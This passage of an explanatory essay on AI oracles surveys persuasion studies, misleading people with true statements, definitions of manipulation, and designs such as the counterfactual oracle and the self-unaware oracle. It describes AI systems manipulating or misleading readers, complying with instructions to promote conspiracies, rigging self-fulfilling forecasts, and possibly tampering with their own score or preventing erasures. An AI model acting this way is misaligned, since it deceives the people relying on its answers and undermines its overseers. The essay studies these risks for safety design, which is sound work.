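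*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with skilled human persuaders. The 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, chose the issues themselves, had about eight hours of paid preparation and earned bonuses for success. They moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI models moved them by 4.6 points more. Professional canvassers moved opinions by 6.9 points, 5.9 fewer than the AI.

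The AI's advantage seems to come from the volume of text it produces. It wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over debaters who had trained against it fell to zero. Limits on reply length therefore have some experimental support.

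AI models can also change what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizable effects on political behaviour as well as attitudes. In the last of the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for talking to a canvasser. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading offers little protection in the bridge example, because the engineer needs to believe YES only until the lorry sets off.

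The best evidence on the other side comes from *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), a field experiment that gave 3,160 Americans a working chatbot. For some of them, the chatbot argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. After eight weeks, their attitudes had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for another group after a single openly persuasive conversation. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the home screen, 40% of the stealth group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income.

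This helps explain why, as *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) points out, studies find strong effects but evidence that AI is swaying people outside them is lacking. An oracle's situation is closer to the single conversation, though, because the engineer raises the subject of the bridge herself and waits for the reply before she decides. She may also resist less than she would with a colleague. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which an AI wrote all the replies but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw no point in trying to persuade a machine.

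### Misleading people with true statements

All of these models had instructions to persuade, so the experiments measure their ability to persuade, not how often they would try to. They also leave open whether a rule against false statements would be enough. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then talked to a model that argued either for or against it. A fact-checking program rated 91% of the theories false. The table shows how far belief moved, on a scale of 0 to 100, in three experiments with OpenAI's GPT-4o.

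| Version of GPT-4o | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |

Instructing the model to be accurate cut the harmful effect by about two-thirds and left the beneficial effect almost unchanged. Part of the reduction came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the model refused to make the case. When it did make the case, its effect was 64% of the standard model's. It still made a few false claims, but most of what it told people was accurate.

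Costello and colleagues call this *paltering*, the use of true statements to mislead. They distinguish the local truth of each claim from the global truth of the conclusion the claims support. An oracle could tell the engineer that inspectors found cracks in 2019, that the chief inspector retired early and that the council hasn't published its latest survey. All three might be true of a sound bridge. *JANUS* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of distortion, draws on older research showing that the order of arguments and the precision of numbers also affect what people conclude.

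Persuaders who are free to lie rarely rely on paltering (misleading people with true statements) alone. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes experiments in which people and models tried to steer others to a wrong answer. Only 51 of 3,563 conversations contained misleading statements but no false ones. Banning lies removes the easier method, so designers who do this should expect more paltering from an oracle that still tries to mislead.

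### Can a rule forbid manipulation?

Designers could extend the semantic rule to "Answer the question truthfully, and do not manipulate the reader." They would then need to define manipulation, and each of the main definitions has difficult cases.

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, define manipulation as deliberately getting around or weakening a person's capacity to reason, whereas rational persuasion offers facts and arguments that the person can weigh. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, similarly defines persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject. Defining manipulation as bypassing reason can be too broad. If a lorry is rolling towards a failing bridge and the oracle flashes STOP in red, the driver brakes before thinking, but few people would call the display manipulation.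 The definition may also be too narrow, because a flood of 37 claims in a quarter of an hour consists entirely of apparent reasons, yet hardly anyone has time to inspect them. In their 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and participants' sense that somebody had lied to them.

Another definition treats manipulation as trickery. The manipulator puts someone into what the philosopher Robert Noggle calls a "faulty mental state", such as a false belief or a misplaced fear. Suppose three bridges of the engineer's type have collapsed and 4,000 are still standing. If she asks whether the design is safe and the oracle describes only the three collapses, she will probably fear it more than she should. But every answer leaves something out, and if she had asked how such bridges fail, the same three cases would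 have been an honest reply. Anyone checking the answer has to judge which omissions mislead. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, human and AI judges agreed less about misleading statements than about any other category, with a kappa of 0.36.

Manipulation can also mean pressure, such as guilt, fear, false urgency or the claim that everybody else agrees. A rule against such pressure could also block accurate warnings. "If you send the lorry, the driver will probably drown, and it will be your fault" appeals to both fear and guilt, and both feelings are appropriate if the bridge is weak. A rule against *unwarranted* pressure would allow the warning in that case, but nobody could apply the rule without knowing whether the bridge is weak.

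Pressure is at least easier to detect than the other two. Akbulut and colleagues looked for eight such cues in an experiment with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. They gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy. In one condition they told it to use the cues, and in another they told it not to deceive people or invent facts. On public policy, 30.3% of its replies contained a cue in the first condition and 8.8% in the second. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how much they changed people's beliefs about policy. In finance, the version told to use the cues strengthened beliefs people already leaned towards more than the other version did. A filter that removed every cue would therefore make an oracle's answers more decent but would not reliably reduce their influence.

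Designers could instead define manipulation by its results. The European Union's AI Act bans certain manipulative techniques only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. A court can apply that test afterwards, but a checker reviewing the oracle's output before the engineer reads it would have to predict what the engineer will do and whether it will hurt anyone.

A rule against manipulation is still worth having. When Costello and colleagues told OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to promote conspiracy theories, it mostly argued against them, and belief fell by 14 points. Three other companies' models complied and raised belief by 16 to 23 points, so developers can evidently train models to resist such instructions but often haven't. Warnings also help. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tested an interface that points out manipulative tactics during a chat, and the average shift towards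 the AI's goal fell from 15.3 points to 3.3. But a detector needs a working definition of these tactics, and a much more capable oracle might find tactics that the definition doesn't cover.

### An oracle that gains nothing from its readers

Designers could instead remove the oracle's reason to manipulate anyone. An oracle is *indifferent* to its readers if its reward is the same whatever they do with its answer. Designers could achieve this by never rewarding the oracle and switching it off before anyone reads its answer, but then it would also have no reason to answer well.

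Armstrong and O'Rourke solve this problem with the counterfactual oracle, which earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. It works as follows:

1. People ask for the value of some quantity F, such as a company's profit next year.
2. The oracle gives an answer, o.
3. With some small probability, say 1 in 100, an *erasure* occurs, which hides the answer from everyone.
4. If there is no erasure, the oracle shuts down with a reward of 0, and only then do people read the answer.
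5. If there is an erasure, an automated system keeps the answer, waits until the true value of F is known, and scores the oracle on how close it came.

The reward is

R = I_E · S(F, o),

where I_E is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 otherwise, and S is a *proper scoring rule*. This is a score whose expected value is highest when the oracle reports its true expectation. The standard example is S = −(F − o)². Given an erasure, its expected value is

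−Var(F | E) − (E(F | E) − o)².

Here E(F | E) is the average value of F that the oracle expects if an erasure occurs, and Var(F | E) measures how uncertain F is in that case. The oracle's answer can't change either, because nobody reads it during an erasure. The answer affects only the last term, so the expected score is highest when o = E(F | E). For example, if the profit is equally likely to be 4 or 8, the expected score is −4 for answering 6 and −8 for answering 8.

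This oracle would gain nothing by putting a bribe in its answer. If people read the answer, the reward is 0 whatever it contains, and if the answer is erased unread, the bribe is scored as a bad prediction. The design therefore doesn't need a definition of manipulation. It removes the oracle's motive to manipulate readers, but people still act on the answers they read and may do something harmful with them.

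### Which number is the answer?

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 invented companies. If nobody saw a prediction, the companies' profits were 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. If people did see it, investors and customers reacted, and the actual profit became 70% of the original figure plus 60% of the prediction. For a company that would otherwise have made 6, publishing the prediction 6 gives

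0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8.

Publishing 7.8 instead wouldn't fix the error, because the profit would rise again.

| Published prediction | Actual profit |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| 6 | 7.8 |
| 7.8 | 8.88 |
| 10.5 | 10.5 |

Three of these numbers could answer the question "What will the profit be?" The counterfactual oracle predicts 6, which is correct for a world in which nobody reads its prediction. When people do read it, the profit is 7.8. The only prediction that comes true when people read it is 10.5, and an oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published predictions would learn to give that one. The prediction would be accurate, but publishing it would raise the profit by 4.5.

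The question's ordinary wording doesn't settle which number the investor wants. If she is deciding whether the company is sound, she probably wants 6. If she is about to buy shares after everyone has read the forecast, she needs to know what will happen, and 6 will mislead her unless she knows how the market reacts. In the experiment, the network's error went to zero for hidden predictions but not for published ones. If people ask about every company equally often, the rule implies that the average squared error for published predictions settles at about 19.

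Accuracy is a worse guide when several predictions would come true. Suppose a company will make 6, but if the oracle predicts at least 10, investors will pay for a new factory and the company will make 14. Predictions of 6 and 14 would both come true. An oracle rewarded for published accuracy could choose either, and so decide whether the factory gets built, whereas the counterfactual oracle has to predict 6.

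### Limits of the counterfactual oracle

The bridge question avoids the puzzle about numbers, since a bridge is equally strong whether or not anyone reads the reply, but the reply is difficult to score. Armstrong and O'Rourke require questions precise enough for an automated system to judge during an erasure. If people ask whether a medical treatment works, they must test the treatment whenever an erasure hides the answer. For the bridge, engineers would have to run a load test after each erasure. They would then find out whether NO was right, unlike the engineer who reads NO and never sends a lorry. No measurement could serve as F for questions such as "How could we design a better bridge?"

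People must also accept that some questions will go unanswered. After an erasure, they may not put the same question to a second oracle, because the first oracle could anticipate that they would read the second oracle's answer. In the company example, if the second oracle is going to publish 6, the first oracle's best prediction is about 7.8. If people always ask another identical oracle until they get an answer, each oracle should expect its own prediction to reach the public through a copy. The best prediction then satisfies o = 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × o, which gives o = 10.5, so the self-fulfilling forecast returns. An engineer with a lorry waiting would be tempted to break this rule after an erasure, which is when the rule matters.

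The erasure can change the world as well. If investors notice that this year's forecast is missing, panic, and sell their shares, the oracle will predict the company's profit after that sell-off.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) builds a counterfactual oracle from a more general method. The system models a world that deliberately differs from the real one, finds the action that would get the most reward there, and performs that action in the real world. For an oracle, the modeled world could be one in which nobody reads its answers. The designers would have to describe that situation correctly in the system's model, whereas in Armstrong and O'Rourke's design they occasionally make it happen in reality.

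### An oracle with no concept of itself

In *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes proposes going further. His oracle builds a detailed model of the world by learning to predict data, such as all the text and video on the internet, but nothing in this model is marked as "me" or "my output". The oracle might learn from news stories that a certain supercomputer in Mexico is running an AI project without identifying itself as that project. If it can't identify any outputs as its own, it can't plan what to achieve with them.

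People can't ask such a system a question, because it doesn't recognize that anyone is talking to it. Byrnes suggests having a simple program search the system's model for the most likely scenario in which, for example, somebody discovers a cure for cancer within ten years. People would then read the scenario and try the treatment it describes.

Once the system has read news reports of an oracle's first success, the most likely route to a cure for Alzheimer's disease can become "scientists in Mexico ask their AI oracle". The system then has to predict what that oracle would say, and if it predicts a manipulative oracle, it will give a manipulative answer. Byrnes thinks this is very unlikely, but he would ask for a scenario in which the discoverers have no access to any AI oracle. This condition resembles the counterfactual oracle's assumption that no one reads its answer, except that it is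 stated in the question.

The main objection is that nobody knows how to build a self-unaware oracle. One commenter agreed that it would probably be safe, but wrote that "we have no idea how to do this". Knowing that you affect the world often helps you predict it, so training for better predictions may itself produce a concept of self. Byrnes withdrew two of his own examples during the discussion. The first was his claim that any program that computes a fixed function without further input is self-unaware. The second was an idealised machine that searches through all possible predictive programs. He conceded that the program it selects might have a concept of itself even if the search doesn't.

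Byrnes still thought that engineers could keep information about the machine's own operation separate from its model of the world, perhaps with a formal proof that the two never mix. Later experience gives some reason to doubt this, because the models that Højmark and colleagues studied reasoned about who was grading them. Systems that begin by predicting text can therefore come to represent their own situation. But developers had trained those models further with rewards, which Byrnes wanted to avoid, so their behavior doesn't show what training on prediction alone would produce.

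Other commenters doubted that a lack of self-awareness is enough. Evolution has no concept of itself, yet it produces organisms that preserve themselves. Similarly, if laboratories keep the oracles whose predictions happen to encourage further funding and shut down the rest, the surviving oracles will be biased in their own favour without planning it. Byrnes replied that repeating what has worked by chance is much easier to control than foresight. That seems right for a single oracle under close supervision, but less so for many projects competing over several years.

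### What people still have to describe

The counterfactual oracle needs a physical rule for erasure. No light from the screen, stray radio signal or backup copy of the answer can reach anyone until the score is final, which could take a year for a question about annual profits. The oracle also mustn't be able to affect the chance of an erasure. If its score is −(F − o)², where o is its prediction and F is the actual value, it loses points in most erasures and gets 0 when there is no erasure, so it would prevent erasures if it could. Designers can avoid this by using a random device outside the box to decide when an erasure happens. They also have to protect the automated system that records F and gives the reward, because an oracle that could alter its score wouldn't need to predict anything.

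Designers can define "profit" as the number in a certain field of a certain database on a certain day, so that scoring a prediction doesn't require understanding what profit is. The oracle then predicts that number, and people have to make sure it corresponds to what they wanted to know. In the experiment, the network received only a marker for one of 26 companies and returned a number, which the researchers interpreted as a profit.

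A self-unaware oracle needs a physical barrier between the state of the machine and its model of the world. Byrnes points out that information could leak across this barrier through a race condition, a bug in which the result depends on which part of a program finishes first. Questions to the oracle also need more interpretation than a database field does. In one of his examples, people ask for a scenario that ends cancer and get one in which a plague kills everyone. They reject it and accept the next scenario, which sounds much better, but its treatment also causes a plague, which the description left out as an irrelevant detail. Byrnes would guard against this with follow-up questions about lifespan, the environment and how the treatment works in the cell, but people have to think of those questions before they give anyone the treatment.
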